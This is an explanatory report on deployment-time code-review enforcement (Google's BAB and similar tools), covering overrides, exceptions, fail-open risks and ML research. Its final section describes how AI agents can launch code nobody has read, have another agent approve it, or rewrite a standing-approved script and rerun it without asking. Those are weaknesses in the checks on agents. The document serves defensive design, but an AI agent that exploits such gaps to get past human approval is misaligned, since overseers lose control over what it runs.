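| The program came from the wrong source location | "Built from mail/experimental. This identity accepts only mail/frontend. Rebuild from there, or propose a policy change." |
| The image has no signature | "No signature found. Build this image with the company's build system." |
| The image registry did not respond | "Could not fetch the signature. The image may be fine. Try again." |

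Without the last message, an engineer might spend an hour rebuilding a program that had nothing wrong with it. Block's software also caches the result when a signature is missing or invalid, because trying again would not help, but it does not cache network failures.

A flexible policy language can still produce good messages. Block writes its policies in Rego, a general-purpose policy language, and its basic policy produces a separate explanation for each violation, in a consistent format. Block's engineers have to write those explanations themselves, which is manageable when one security team writes the policies. At Google, each service's owners write their own policies, and many of them would probably not bother to add explanations.

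## Moving from audit-only to blocking

A company that turned on a policy check overnight would refuse jobs that its engineers have run for years. Some of those jobs would have no provenance because a team builds them with its own scripts, and others would use settings that nobody checked in. Spradlin and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, a mistake in such a control can cause an outage. A company can therefore run the check in audit-only mode first, which logs policy violations but lets the jobs start. Eventually the company has to begin refusing jobs, and Google now does so much sooner for new projects than it once did.

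### Three modes in 2021, two in 2024

Long's summary of the 2019 white paper lists three modes. Deploy-time audit records violations at launch, deploy-time enforcement blocks jobs that have violations, and continuous verification checks jobs that are already running. Long presents them in order of increasing security, so a team can start with the audit and move to the stricter modes later.

Google's May 2024 text has only the last two. It adds that in rare cases a service can opt out of enforcement with an adequate justification. It does not mention an audit mode or explain its absence. The evidence that one ever existed is also second-hand. Google's 2019 announcement of the white paper described an enforcement service and an audit trail of the code and configuration that jobs used, but a company can keep a record of launches while refusing every job that breaks the rules. In *Privileged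 Access Management in Google Cloud Platform*, Google Cloud (2020) wrote that the check alerts service owners when a deployment falls short, which would fit either an audit mode or continuous verification.

The practical difference may be small. Under the 2024 text, continuous verification covers every job, whatever happened at launch. If a service opts out of enforcement, its non-compliant jobs still start and its owners hear about them after the next check, which is roughly what a deploy-time audit would achieve, only later. The bigger change is that a team now needs a good reason to avoid blocking, whereas any team could begin with auditing in Long's version. Continuous verification also no longer looks like a third step, since it runs alongside enforcement from the start.

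### What an audit-only period can find

The product that Google sells to cloud customers still has an audit-only mode. According to Google Cloud, each rule in a policy either blocks images that break it and logs the reason, or runs in "Dry Run: Audit Log Only", which lets them start and logs the details. Customers can filter the log for blocked deployments, dry-run violations, emergency overrides and launches that went ahead because the check itself had an error. Separating these is useful because the service's owners usually need to fix a dry-run violation, while an error in the check means the checker needs fixing.

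An audit-only period tests the policy as well as the jobs. If someone misspells a folder name in Gmail's policy, every Gmail job will appear in the log as a violation. The owners can then correct the policy before it blocks any jobs.

Audit-only mode does not stop unreviewed code from running. Until blocking is turned on, the mailbox-copying program described earlier would still start, receive Gmail's certificate and read the mail. The system would log the violation, but the mail would be copied before anyone read the log.

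Even if the log is clean, some jobs may not have run during the audit. Two weeks of auditing will probably miss a job that runs at the end of each quarter, and will almost certainly miss one that moves a service to another data centre after a failure. Those jobs would first be checked after blocking had begun, and the failover job would be checked during an outage. Owners can avoid this by launching their rare jobs during the audit.

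### Fixing problems instead of preventing them

According to Lees and Chuvakin, Google started with monitoring policies in dry-run mode when it first introduced Binary Authorization. Monitoring revealed existing problems, such as outdated software, without affecting production. But the operations team ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically starts with enforcement and uses monitoring only briefly, to check that the rules are correct.

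Suppose that during the audit-only phase a clean-up team repairs 30 violations a week, while engineers introduce 30 new ones without noticing, because their jobs still start. The backlog doesn't shrink. Once the check blocks jobs, the engineer who caused the violation sees the refusal, probably while the change is still fresh in their mind, and the violation never reaches the clean-up team.

The article uses one name for both BAB and the cloud product, so it is unclear whether Google learned this lesson from BAB, from its own use of the cloud product, or from both. Lees and Chuvakin's account of the early days uses the cloud product's terms "projects" and "dry-run mode". It also mentions outdated security scans, which are not among BAB's default requirements. The account is a recollection and gives no figures for how much effort Google wasted or how long the monitoring lasted. The reasoning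 about backlogs applies to either system.

Lees and Chuvakin still tell customers to begin in dry run, which seems similar to the approach Google moved away from, but most customers begin with existing systems. An existing project may have hundreds of old violations, and Lees and Chuvakin concede that nobody can completely avoid cleaning up such projects. Blocking from the first day disrupts almost nobody on a new project, which has no old violations.

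They also recommend that a company first refuse programs that its official build system did not sign, and only later require proof of vulnerability scans or approval from testers. Google likewise advises starting with a base set of requirements, and points out that a company may need to introduce formal code review before it can enforce review at launch. A company copying BAB could therefore choose between logging and blocking separately for each requirement. For example, it could refuse programs without provenance while only logging unreviewed settings, since the habit of using unreviewed settings is often harder to change.

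### Checking jobs that have already started

Blocking at launch says nothing about jobs that are already running. On Borg, according to Google, a BAB process runs at least once a day and compares jobs with the current version of their policies. It catches a job in several situations:

- **The policy changed after the job started.** A mail server that has run for a month may contain code from a folder that Gmail's owners stopped accepting last week.
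- **Someone used the emergency override**, so the job never had to pass.
- **The check was unavailable at launch** and the system let the job through. Spradlin and colleagues give this reason for checking again afterwards, although Google's 2024 text does not mention it for BAB.

Jobs that started before a policy existed matter most when a company first introduces the policy, because that includes every job then running. Google Cloud's product regularly logs running containers that violate an updated policy or that started under dry run or an override.

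When BAB finds a violation, it notifies the service's owners so that they can reduce the risk. Google does not describe any automatic shutdown and gives no reason for this. One possible reason is that automatic shutdowns could let a typo in Gmail's policy take down Gmail. A notice is less likely to cause an outage, but it has no effect until someone acts on it.

If only the owners of a service received notices of its violations, a malicious member of that team could dismiss the notice about their own job. In 2020, Google Cloud described a central security team that also monitored exceptions, in what it called deployment integrity logs, to make sure that unreviewed code did not run in privileged environments. A company copying the daily check should probably also send such a team every notice about an identity with access to sensitive data.

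A check that runs once a day can also be almost a day late. A program that copies mailboxes needs only minutes, and one that copies model weights might also finish before the check runs. Google describes the process as covering jobs that started and "might still be running", which suggests that it works from a record of launches and could report a job that has already finished. The owners would then learn about a theft too late to stop it, though they could still investigate it and cut off the account involved.

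### What to write down at launch

To judge a job a day later, the checker needs to know exactly what started. Spradlin and colleagues recommend logging the full launch request, but they found on Borg that this was not enough. A Borg job request can refer to packages, which hold the program's files, and to allocs, which are blocks of a machine's resources reserved in advance, but it doesn't include their details. To reconstruct what a job consisted of, Google had to combine its job, alloc and package logs.

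Combining logs works only if all of them are complete and cover the same period. If a company kept job requests for a year but package records for a month, it could not fully reconstruct any job older than a month. A company building a new check can avoid most of this trouble by having the checker save everything it used for each decision in one place: the identity, the hash of each image, the provenance, the settings and the version of the policy.

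Spradlin and colleagues say that people need a way to test a policy change before committing to it. The audit log can also serve this purpose if it records the facts behind each decision. The owners can then run last month's launches against the proposed policy and count how many would fail. A log of only "pass" or "fail" results isn't enough, because those results depend on the old policy.

### When the check itself is down

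If the checker does not respond, a fail-open system starts the job and a fail-closed system refuses it. Spradlin and colleagues say that failing open is often necessary to keep services available, especially early in a rollout. In a fail-closed system, a broken checker stops every launch, possibly including the one that would repair the checker.

If the system fails open, an attacker who can overload the checker or cut it off from the network can start any program while the checker is down. The system should log each launch that skipped the check, evaluate it as soon as the checker recovers, and raise an alarm if many such launches occur in a short time. If evaluation waited for the next daily run, the job could finish before anyone caught it.

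Google has not said plainly whether BAB fails open or closed. The 2024 text suggests that it fails closed in at least some cases, because it describes the emergency override as also being a backup for when a BAB failure would otherwise block a deployment. A fail-open system would have little need for that backup. When a fail-closed system with an override fails, a person must decide to start the job, give a reason and trigger a notification, whereas a fail-open system starts the job automatically.

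A company could reasonably have the check fail closed for identities that can reach sensitive data and fail open for the rest. For identities still in audit-only mode, the check fails open by definition. In Kubernetes, for example, an administrator can decide for each admission webhook whether a failed call rejects the request or lets it through.

### Volunteers, then accountable owners

Google made BAB mandatory across the company, and says the biggest influence on its success was finding people to drive the change in each product group. Before making anything mandatory, it asked for volunteers among a handful of service owners who saw an immediate benefit in enforcement and were willing to give feedback. It then set up a formal change-management team to track progress, and finally identified an accountable owner in each product team to carry out the work.

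Teams that volunteer for enforcement can point out confusing error messages while few people depend on the system and the messages are easy to fix. These teams probably have tidy builds already, so a company that uses their violations to estimate the work left in the rollout will underestimate it.

Google had an easier starting point than most companies because nearly everyone there used the same source control, review process, build system and deployment system, and code review was already part of the culture. Lees and Chuvakin call enforcing rules across teams with different tools a huge challenge, and suggest that the central team act as a consultant, giving the others guidelines, tools and templates. A company with five build systems would have to produce trustworthy provenance from all five, or move teams off some of them, before it could block anything.

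Google calls compliance "a great motivator" and gives the example of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that requires listed companies to maintain controls over their financial reporting. These include controls over who can change the software behind the accounts. Before BAB, Google staff verified these controls manually with the help of an internal system. Google then used the services' BAB policies to automate many of the checks, which let the compliance team cover more services. Service owners therefore get something in return for the new restriction, because the policy replaces manual work.

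Compliance requirements alone may not lead a company to adopt blocking, however. An auditor who wants proof that people reviewed every change might accept a complete log with a documented explanation of each exception, which an audit-only system can supply. The argument for blocking jobs is that an insider could otherwise read the data before anyone checked the log.

### An invented rollout

Suppose a company starts 40,000 jobs a day under 200 service identities (all figures here are invented). It turns on the check in audit-only mode and finds that 6 per cent of job starts, or 2,400 a day, violate a policy. If it had blocked violations from the first day, it would have refused an average of 100 jobs an hour.

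The company sorts the failures by cause and repairs what it can:

| Cause | Failing starts a day | Repair | Still failing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings that nobody checked in | 1,080 | Check in the settings of three scheduled jobs | 216 |
| Program built outside the official build system | 600 | Move the teams' builds to the official system | 40 |
| Reviewed code from a folder the policy does not list | 420 | Correct the policies, with review | 20 |
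| Outside software without provenance | 180 | Import the source and build it internally | 10 |
| The check did not finish | 96 | Retry automatically | 6 |
| No known explanation | 24 | Investigate each one | 24 |
| **Total** | **2,400** | | **316** |

The largest group is the easiest to fix. Three scheduled jobs each start every five minutes, or 288 times a day, for a total of 864 starts. Checking in three settings files therefore removes more than a third of all the failures. The other 216 come from engineers who type flags by hand at launch, and no single change will fix those. The number of distinct causes is a better estimate of the work than the number of failures.

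The code in the third row had been reviewed, but a team moved it to a new folder and forgot to update the policy. This was not a security problem, and blocking would have stopped engineers from running reviewed code because of an outdated policy.

The 24 unexplained starts are the smallest group but deserve the most attention. Most will probably have ordinary explanations, but one might be a program built from a private working copy that ran at three in the morning under an identity with access to customer records. Audit-only mode would not have stopped that program, and the company would have found out the next day at the earliest.

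After the repairs, 316 starts a day still fail, or about 0.8 per cent. This assumes that engineers add no new violations during the clean-up, which Google's experience suggests is optimistic. The failures are also unevenly spread across identities. Suppose they all come from 35 identities. The company can switch the other 165 to blocking at once without refusing any job it saw during the audit. Blocking also stops new violations under those 165, so the clean-up team has only 35 identities left to deal with.

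### When to switch an identity

Google has not published a threshold for moving a service to blocking. A single target for the whole company would be a poor one anyway, since it would leave 165 ready identities waiting for the 35 that are not. The following conditions for each identity seem reasonable:

- For the past 30 days, the owners have been able to explain every violation and have repaired its cause.
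- That period included the identity's rare jobs, such as quarter-end reports and recovery from a data-centre failure, or the owners launched them as a test.
- The checker answered quickly and almost always, and the company has decided what happens when it does not.
- An engineer outside the security team has fixed a violation using only the error message.
- Somebody on the team has tried the emergency override and knows what it triggers.

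New identities should skip this and block from the start, after a short period for checking the rules. Among existing identities, those that can reach the most sensitive data should come first, even though they are rarely the easiest. A team under pressure to show progress will be tempted to start with the easy ones. In the invented company, blocking on 165 of 200 identities would give 82.5 per cent coverage, but if the remaining 35 included the identity that reads customer records, an attacker would use that one. A better measure is the percentage of identities with access to sensitive data that are in blocking mode.

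A rollout can stay in audit-only mode for a long time without anyone deciding to keep it there. One sign is a violation count that stays flat while people are fixing violations. Another is that new services still start in audit-only mode because the old ones did. Owners may stop reading a notice they receive every day, or have no deadline for switching their service to blocking. The count can also fall because owners have loosened their policies. Whoever tracks the rollout should therefore count policy changes alongside violations, and look closely at any change that requires only auditable code where submitted code was required before.

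Setting a deadline for each identity to start blocking would solve most of this problem. After that, blocking would be the default, and a team that wanted to stay in audit-only mode would have to justify it, as Google's services must when they opt out of enforcement.

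## Emergency overrides and standing exceptions

Even a service that blocks unreviewed jobs sometimes has to run one, and Google allows this in two ways. An emergency override starts one job that the policy would refuse, without changing the policy for later jobs. A standing exception relaxes the policy for a service until someone changes it back. An override should raise an alarm every time, while an exception may need approval only once.

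### How an override works

Suppose one of Gmail's backends fails at three in the morning. The engineer on call wants to change the setting that tells the frontend jobs which backend to use. Normally, the engineer would check in the new setting, find a reviewer and wait for the deployment. Spradlin and colleagues give a similar example, in which the reviewed change might take too long. According to Google, the engineer can do the following instead:

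1. Submit the job with an emergency response flag, which overrides the block.
2. Write a justification as part of the request.

BAB then logs the job's details, including the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code. It also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service identity.

The flag presumably bypasses only the policy check. Borg still limits who may start jobs as Gmail, so an attacker would need the account of someone who runs the service.

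The code may never have reached the repository, so without the snapshot an investigator might have a program and no source to read. But Google accepts that emergency code may not be verifiably built, and in that case no signed provenance links the snapshot to the program that ran. Google does not explain how it ensures that the two match.

Like the daily check, the notices can come too late to prevent a theft. An engineer could start the mailbox-copying program with the justification "mail delivery outage" and copy the mail before anyone responded. The override allows the unilateral access that BAB is meant to prevent, and relies on other people to notice misuse.

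A stricter design would require a second person to approve the override before the job starts. In *Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of Google's book on secure systems, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues argue that this kind of approval lets engineers skip the repository and code review in an incident without giving one person broad power. Google's paper does not mention this requirement for BAB overrides, although Google does require a colleague's approval for emergency access to its most basic services. The drawback is that a second person must be available whenever an override is needed. Barrett and colleagues also warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager's request, and suggest letting approvers refer doubtful cases to a security team afterwards.

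### Why operators would not accept blocking without one

Google says its first priority in an outage is to restore the service as quickly as possible. Gmail's operators would be unlikely to accept a rule that kept it down while they looked for a reviewer. *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, by Adkins, Valchev and colleagues, advises companies to offer an emergency bypass when they introduce a strict control, to reassure nervous teams that they won't lose control of their systems. It does not describe a team that refused a control without a bypass, so the claim that operators would refuse is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

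The override is also Google's backup if BAB fails, but it works only if it does not depend on the part that is broken. The same is true of the log entry and notices that record its use. Google says that BAB produces these, but does not say what produces them when BAB is down.

Spradlin and colleagues describe a similar problem with logs. If the logging system is unavailable, the machine that controls the cluster can save an entry on its own disk, but that machine may fail or run out of space before it can pass the entry on. They call this a challenging area and say they are still developing solutions. An attacker could use an override during a logging outage to reduce the chance of leaving a record.

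Barrett and colleagues recommend that companies restrict access to any emergency bypass, usually to site reliability engineers, monitor every use and test it regularly. Without regular tests, engineers may discover during an outage that the bypass no longer works.

### The override that Google sells

In Google Cloud's Kubernetes product, an engineer makes an emergency override of the policy, also called "breakglass," by adding a label to the pod's specification. According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, the system logs the override whether or not the image would have passed.

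Logging every override reveals habitual use as well as violations. An engineer might add the label to every deployment to avoid trouble, even though all the images would pass. If the log recorded only images that would have failed, nobody would notice the habit until it let a bad image through. Google does not say whether BAB logs unnecessary overrides.

In other respects the product gives less protection by default than BAB. The label is set to "true" and cannot record a reason. Customers can review the log by hand or set up an automatic alert, but neither happens by default. Google Cloud does ask for a written reason on Cloud Run, which runs containers without the customer managing a cluster.

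The label can also turn an override into a standing exception by accident. Engineers usually create pods from a template. If an engineer adds the label to the template during an outage and forgets to remove it, every later pod from that template will bypass the policy. The log will record each one, but after a few weeks the entries will look routine. The last step in Google Cloud's instructions is to remove the label. An older marker that Google Cloud no longer recommends still works, so a company searching its files for forgotten overrides has to look for both.

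### Why overrides must be rare

Spradlin and colleagues say that every override must trigger an alarm and a prompt audit. They add that overrides should be rare, because too many would make it hard to tell an attack from ordinary use.

Suppose an audit takes 20 minutes. The auditor reads the justification, confirms there was an outage, compares the code with the last reviewed version and checks that a reviewed job has since replaced the emergency one.

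| Overrides a day | Audit time a day | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes | Part of one person's day |
| 50 | 16 hours 40 minutes | About 2 full-time auditors |
| 500 | 166 hours 40 minutes | About 21 full-time auditors |

The last figure assumes that auditors spend eight hours a day reviewing overrides. If overrides arrive seven days a week and auditors work five, the company needs about 29 auditors. With 500 overrides a day and only two auditors, each override would get less than two minutes, which is enough time to read the justification but not the code.

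Five hundred overrides a day can look rare as a percentage of jobs. At Borg's 2019 submission rate, eight clusters together received about 645,000 jobs a day, so 500 overrides would have been fewer than one in a thousand. The number of overrides each auditor has to handle is therefore more informative than the percentage.

Software can do some of the review if justifications have a fixed format. Barrett and colleagues describe how Google attaches a reference such as a bug or ticket number to events in its audit logs, so that a program can check each event against its ticket. They say this has been key to scaling Google's audits. For an override, a program could check that the ticket existed before the job started and concerned the same service. If that settled nine out of ten cases, people would have to examine 50 of every 500 overrides. But an attacker could wait for a real outage and cite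 its ticket, so auditors should also examine a random sample of the cases that passed.

Google's two notices go to groups that are likely to catch different things. Barrett and colleagues explain that at Google the team concerned usually reviews emergency access, for example in a weekly meeting about the last on-call shift. Teammates know the work and may notice that someone keeps using emergency access to reach a resource they don't need. A central team is better at finding outside attackers, who may compromise one team and then use its access to reach another. Each team alone might see only one or two odd events and dismiss them.

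These reviews can also reduce the number of overrides. If a team needs the override every Friday for the same task, it probably lacks a safe tool for that task. Google applies this reasoning to staff requests for access to production systems, which it audits periodically with the aim of making them unnecessary. Google says it grants access to its most basic services so seldom that a security team audits every grant. This is the closest Google comes to publishing a rate, but it describes people's access to systems, not jobs that bypass BAB. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that values auditing, audits can become rubber stamps and overrides can become routine.

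### Standing exceptions

Google's 2024 paper describes three ways in which a service can operate under less than the default rule for an indefinite period:

| Arrangement | What can start | What the daily check can report | Published condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out from blocking | Any job, even if it breaks the policy | Every job that breaks the policy | "Rare cases", with "an adequate justification" |
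| Weaker policy, such as one that requires only auditable code | Unreviewed code that Google can trace to its source | Only jobs that break the weaker policy | No access to sensitive data, or an approved exception in "rare circumstances" |
| BAB turned off | Any job | Presumably nothing | Same as for a weaker policy |

The paper treats its exemption for experimental machine-learning code separately.

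Opting out of blocking preserves the most information, because the full policy stays in place and owners still get notices about jobs that break it. A weaker policy stops the notices, because the same jobs now comply. A team that is tired of the notices therefore has a reason to ask for a weaker policy even if an opt-out would solve its problem. Turning BAB off probably also removes a job from the audit trail, which Google describes as covering the code and configuration of "BAB-enabled jobs". Block has a similar gap, because its check never collects the signed build details of images that have an exception.

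Google has not published how many services have an exception, who approves exceptions or whether they expire. Every policy change needs review, but the reviewer could be a teammate who wants the same exception. Google's teams may be able to see in the internal conformance data which services are exempt.

Expiry matters because the exempt team has little reason to give up an exception. Suppose a reporting service gets one because its old build tool cannot produce provenance. Two years later, the team has replaced the tool and the service has gained access to customer records. The exception still applies, and the only effect the owners would notice from removing it is that some jobs might fail. Adkins and colleagues advise companies that depart from normal procedure in a crisis to say when they expect to return to it, and to record each departure so they can fix it afterwards. An expiry date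 would similarly set a time to return to normal procedure, and the owners would have to ask again if they still needed the exception.

### Whether exceptions empty the rule

One argument against exceptions is that an attacker needs only one, just as an attacker could use a single sensitive identity that a rollout had not reached. Exempt services may also be unusually exposed, because teams ask for exceptions where the rule is most inconvenient, which is often where people change code in a hurry or start jobs by hand. If exceptions never expire, they accumulate. On this view, a strict policy with a generous exception process restricts only the careful teams.

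One argument for allowing exceptions is that engineers who cannot get one will find another way around the rule, and nobody will log it. For example, a team could get approval for a small program that downloads a script and runs it. The program would meet all of BAB's default requirements, and the team could then use it to run unreviewed scripts for years. Barrett and colleagues similarly warn that people who lack a proper place to test will test in production and get around the controls. With a logged exception, the security team at least knows which services to watch.

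Google's experience with another control suggests that exceptions can be easy to get without making a rule useless. Employees' computers run only software on an approved list, but a set number of colleagues can approve an unlisted program through a portal called Upvote. Employees have sometimes approved video games, but Adkins and colleagues say the system has been very effective at keeping malware out. They give no figures, and employees approving a game do not have to judge a plausible excuse prepared by an insider.

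The reply works better for overrides and opt-outs than for services with BAB turned off. An override leaves a record of each job, and so does an opt-out if the audit trail continues. When BAB is off, the company may have a record of the decision to turn it off but no record of the jobs that ran afterwards, which is only slightly better than an unlogged bypass.

A company could settle much of this argument with its own data, and so could Google if it published the figures:

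- **Reach.** How many identities with access to sensitive data have each kind of exception? Exceptions on services that can reach only public data do little harm, but a single one on the mail store could undo most of the benefit.
- **Age.** How old are the exceptions, and how many end each year? If most are older than the problem that justified them, the critics are right about accumulation.
- **Use of overrides.** How many overrides happen each day, how many were linked to a real outage, and how long did each job run before reviewed code replaced it?
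- **Audit speed.** arc42's *Least Privilege*, a page from an open project on software architecture, gives an example of a rule that a company could measure: an approved ticket for every emergency escalation, automatic expiry within four hours and a completed review within two business days.
- **Detection.** How often do auditors catch a false justification? Security staff could start a harmless program under a plausible excuse and time how long it takes for someone to question it.

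Unlogged bypasses are the hardest to count. A company could look for them by comparing the programs running on its machines with the jobs that passed the check, and by searching for approved programs that download and run other code. If those programs became more common after it tightened its exceptions, that would support the reply.

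## Why experimental machine-learning code strains the rule

Google's 2024 paper contains one more exception, which covers much of an AI company's daily work. Google writes that a few cases do not suit human code review before deployment, "notably iterative development of machine learning code and high-frequency data analysis". Google says it has "alternative controls" for these cases but does not describe the controls.

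The exception mentions only human review, so Google may still require its own build system to produce the program and record the source. Its 18-month retention rule would fit that requirement, because investigators could later read the code an experiment ran. This is an inference that Google does not confirm.

### What the alternative controls might be

Nothing found in Google's other papers identifies these controls. Some of the papers do describe measures that could make up for a missing review.

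Google's closest equivalent for experimental code is to run it on separate machines. In its paper on production services, Google says that BAB may slow down the early development of new systems and experiments that use no sensitive data, so some jobs must always run without it. Google sorts jobs into four classes by their security needs. A job with neither BAB nor a sandbox goes into the lowest class and can run only on development machines, away from the jobs that handle user data. Borg normally separates containers on the same machine with ordinary operating-system boundaries, which are weaker than those between virtual machines. An experiment that exploited a flaw in the operating system could therefore attack other containers on its machine. Google accepts this risk on development machines because the better-protected jobs that share them cannot start new jobs, which keeps the damage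 on those machines.

Isolating an experiment protects other jobs, but not the data that the experiment's own identity may read. Google's example of an experiment suited to running without Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) improves the encoding of data that is already public. An AI company's experiments often fine-tune or test its newest model, so the code that changes most often needs access to the company's most valuable files. In those cases, Google's reason for leaving BAB off no longer applies.

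Google also uses software that examines a training job's datasets before training starts and blocks uses that a policy forbids, such as training on data without the necessary consent (Novak, Deutscher and colleagues, *Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data*). This requires the training system to declare all its inputs and outputs in advance. Google logs which job read or wrote which data. These controls test whether a job may use a dataset for a given purpose, without anyone reading the job's code. A program could declare a permitted dataset and then misuse it, although the log might show where the data went.

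The third candidate is monitoring. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande) describes a detection team that looks for suspicious code and for attempts to steal AI-related intellectual property. Like BAB's daily check, this team may notice a theft only after it has happened.

If these are the alternative controls, Google replaces a second engineer's review with limits on what an experiment can access and records of what it did. That may be reasonable for experiments on public data. It is much harder to judge for experiments on model weights, because Google has not said whether the exception covers them.

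### How research differs from production

Google attributes BAB's adoption partly to conditions that existed before it. The table compares them with machine-learning research.

| Condition | Google's production services | Machine-learning research |
|---|---|---|
| Source control | Most teams used one system | Researchers often take ad hoc steps that no central configuration records |
| Build system | Most teams used one system | One model's training may span several systems and frameworks |
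| Review | Engineers already reviewed each other's code | People can review code, but would struggle to review every change to billions of training examples |
| Identity | Each service had its own identity and permissions | A researcher's next experiment may need different data from the last one |
| What runs | Containers in a fairly uniform environment | People may add code or data to a process that is already running |

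The identity entry in the right-hand column is an inference. The column's other entries come from Grzelak and colleagues and from *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). Both sources present them as general tendencies, not measurements.

Research strains the rule because people change the code or the settings between launches. Short jobs and frequent launches are not a problem in themselves, since Borg already handles both. One review covers a thousand launches of the same program with the same settings.

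Some research, such as a large pretraining run, is more like a production launch. Novak and colleagues observe that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, generally involves fewer researchers and fewer datasets than fine-tuning, where researchers may mix data from many sources or pick examples by hand. Few people start a large run, and waiting a day for a review matters little if the run lasts for weeks.

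A review at launch may not cover the whole run. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that because training is expensive, many training libraries let people load new code or data into a running process instead of restarting it. An engineer could add an unreviewed change in the third week, after a colleague approved the run in the first.

A company can use its scheduler's logs to see how much of its computing goes to a few large runs. If the share is high, reviewing those runs would cover most of the machine time but much less of the risk, because copying a model's weights takes little computing and a job that does so could go unnoticed among thousands of small experiments.

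Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest treating a training run as a kind of build, with the training code and datasets as its sources and the model as the finished package. The model can then have signed provenance, just as a program does. Google was still introducing this for its models in April 2024. It found SLSA's higher build levels particularly hard to reach, because training takes a long time, uses a lot of hardware and is difficult to isolate. If an ordinary program has no provenance, an engineer can usually rebuild it in minutes, but few companies would repeat a large training run for that reason.

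### Reviewed programs that run unreviewed code

In 2019, Google described code identity as trusting reviewed code to have "specific semantics", meaning that someone who has read the code knows what the program will do. This works for a mail server, but not for a program built to run whatever code a user supplies.

A common example is a notebook server, which hosts interactive documents where researchers type code and run it piece by piece. Suppose a company reviews the server's code, builds it with the official build system and checks in its settings, so that every launch meets BAB's default requirements. After the policy check has finished, a researcher opens a notebook in a browser and types ten lines that copy a set of model weights to another storage bucket.

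Other research tools have the same gap:

| What the reviewed program uses | What someone can change without another review |
|---|---|
| A notebook | All the code typed after launch |
| A script in shared storage | The script's contents, while its path stays the same |
| A configuration file in shared storage | Which functions the program calls, and with which values |
| A saved model | Instructions in the file that run when the program loads it |
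| A running training process | Code or data loaded part-way through |

BAB's default rule on settings would catch a researcher who pointed the program at a different script, but not one who edited the script without changing its path. Putting the script inside the container image would close this gap, because any edit would then change the image's hash. But researchers use shared storage to avoid building a new image for every small change.

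Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured a similar problem in ordinary software projects. He chose 20 public repositories in which an approved file, such as a deployment script, leads to other files that the run also reads. Of 542 commits that changed at least one of these files, 296 (54.6 per cent) left the approved file untouched, so a check that compared only that file's hash would have missed them. These were normal edits, not attacks, and the true share is uncertain because a few repositories account for many of the commits. Such changes can still have serious consequences. In one demonstration, Hossen edited a single line in a separate settings file and reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero.

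Saved models can also contain code, though people tend to think of them as data. Python's built-in format for saving objects, pickle, can store instructions that run when a program loads the file, and some popular model formats use pickle internally. Suppose a researcher has no access to the company's best model, but an evaluation job does, and that job also loads models saved by any researcher. If the researcher hides instructions in a saved model and submits it for evaluation, the job will carry them out under its own identity, even though reviewers have read every line of the evaluation program and its provenance is correct. Formats that store only weights, such as Safetensors, would prevent this particular attack.

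Google says BAB alone is not sufficient for production programs that process arbitrary untrusted data, including those that host other people's code, and that these programs must also run in a sandbox. A notebook server would presumably fall into this group, even if its own code had been carefully reviewed. Sandboxing can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage, depending on the job and the type of sandbox. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that sandboxing is harder on the specialised hardware used for training. A research cluster may therefore have to give up some of its most expensive computing capacity to get the protection that Google considers necessary.

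Settings cause a different problem. When an engineer added a flag that wrote every email to a log, BAB correctly refused the job. A researcher who lowers the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the weights, from 0.0003 to 0.0001 is also using an unreviewed setting, but testing that change is the experiment. Applying the rule strictly would require a reviewer for every trial. Exempting settings would let researchers change the learning rate freely, but it would also let them change the output path to a bucket outside the company. Somebody who knows the program has to decide which settings are harmless, and decide again whenever the program gains a new one.

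### An invented example of the cost

Suppose an AI company has 200 researchers, and each launches 10 changed runs a day (all figures here are invented). If every changed run needs a ten-minute review, the company needs 2,000 reviews and about 333 hours of reviewing a day. The total depends heavily on how many runs one review can cover:

| What one review covers | Reviews a day | Reviewing time a day | Full-time reviewers |
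|---|---|---|---|
| One changed run | 2,000 | 333 hours | About 42 |
| Five related runs | 400 | 67 hours | About 8 |
| A researcher's whole day | 200 | 33 hours | About 4 |

The reviewers in the first row would work eight hours a day without a break. If the researchers reviewed each other's runs instead, each would spend 100 minutes a day reviewing. Review times would vary widely around the ten-minute average, because a new learning rate takes less time to check and a new training method takes more.

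Grouping runs works well when a researcher can plan them in advance, for example by testing 20 learning rates at once, but badly when each result determines the next experiment. The last row would require researchers to plan the afternoon's experiments in the morning.

Waiting for reviews may slow research more than the work of reviewing does. Suppose each run takes an hour, and a researcher needs its result before choosing the next one. Without reviews, the researcher can complete eight runs in an eight-hour day. If each run has to wait four hours for review, a researcher who requests the first review in the morning completes one run that day. If a reviewer approved the first run overnight, the researcher completes two.

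A half-hour wait would allow five runs a day, but the company would need more reviewers than the table suggests, because they would have to be free at almost any moment. Researchers could do other work during a four-hour wait, so they would not lose all of that time. But someone who has to wait four hours to change one number will probably ask for a notebook, which passes the launch check once and needs no further reviews that day.

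### What a second person means when an agent writes the code

The example assumes that people write and launch the experiments. AI agents can now write code, run commands and start jobs with little supervision, often using the credentials of the person they work for. Requiring approval from someone other than the author then becomes ambiguous:

- **The agent writes the code and its user approves it.** One person has looked at the change. An attacker who takes over that person's account controls both the agent and the approval.
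- **The agent writes the code, and its user and a colleague both approve it.** This meets SLSA's strictest source level but takes up the time of two reviewers.
- **One agent writes the code and another approves it.** Possibly nobody has read it. If the same user can instruct both agents, the approval adds no protection against that user.
- **The agent writes and launches the job using its user's account.** The log names the user, who may never have seen the program.

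An AI reviewer may be good at noticing problems in code, but it stops one account from acting alone only if the person seeking approval cannot change the reviewer's instructions. Two copies of the same model may also miss the same problems, so an attacker who disguised code well enough to get it past one would probably get it past the other.

### Do agents make the rule more necessary or impossible?

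Agents make the rule more necessary because they produce code that nobody has read. Until recently, an engineer who launched an unreviewed program had usually written it and knew what it did, but the person responsible for an agent's code may not know what it does.

Approvals given to agents can also be much broader than they appear. Users often let an agent repeat a command without asking again, and Hossen found that the two agent programs he studied check these standing approvals only against the text of the command. If a researcher gives "python train.py" standing approval, the agent can rewrite train.py and run it again without asking. A check that covered the program's contents would detect the change.

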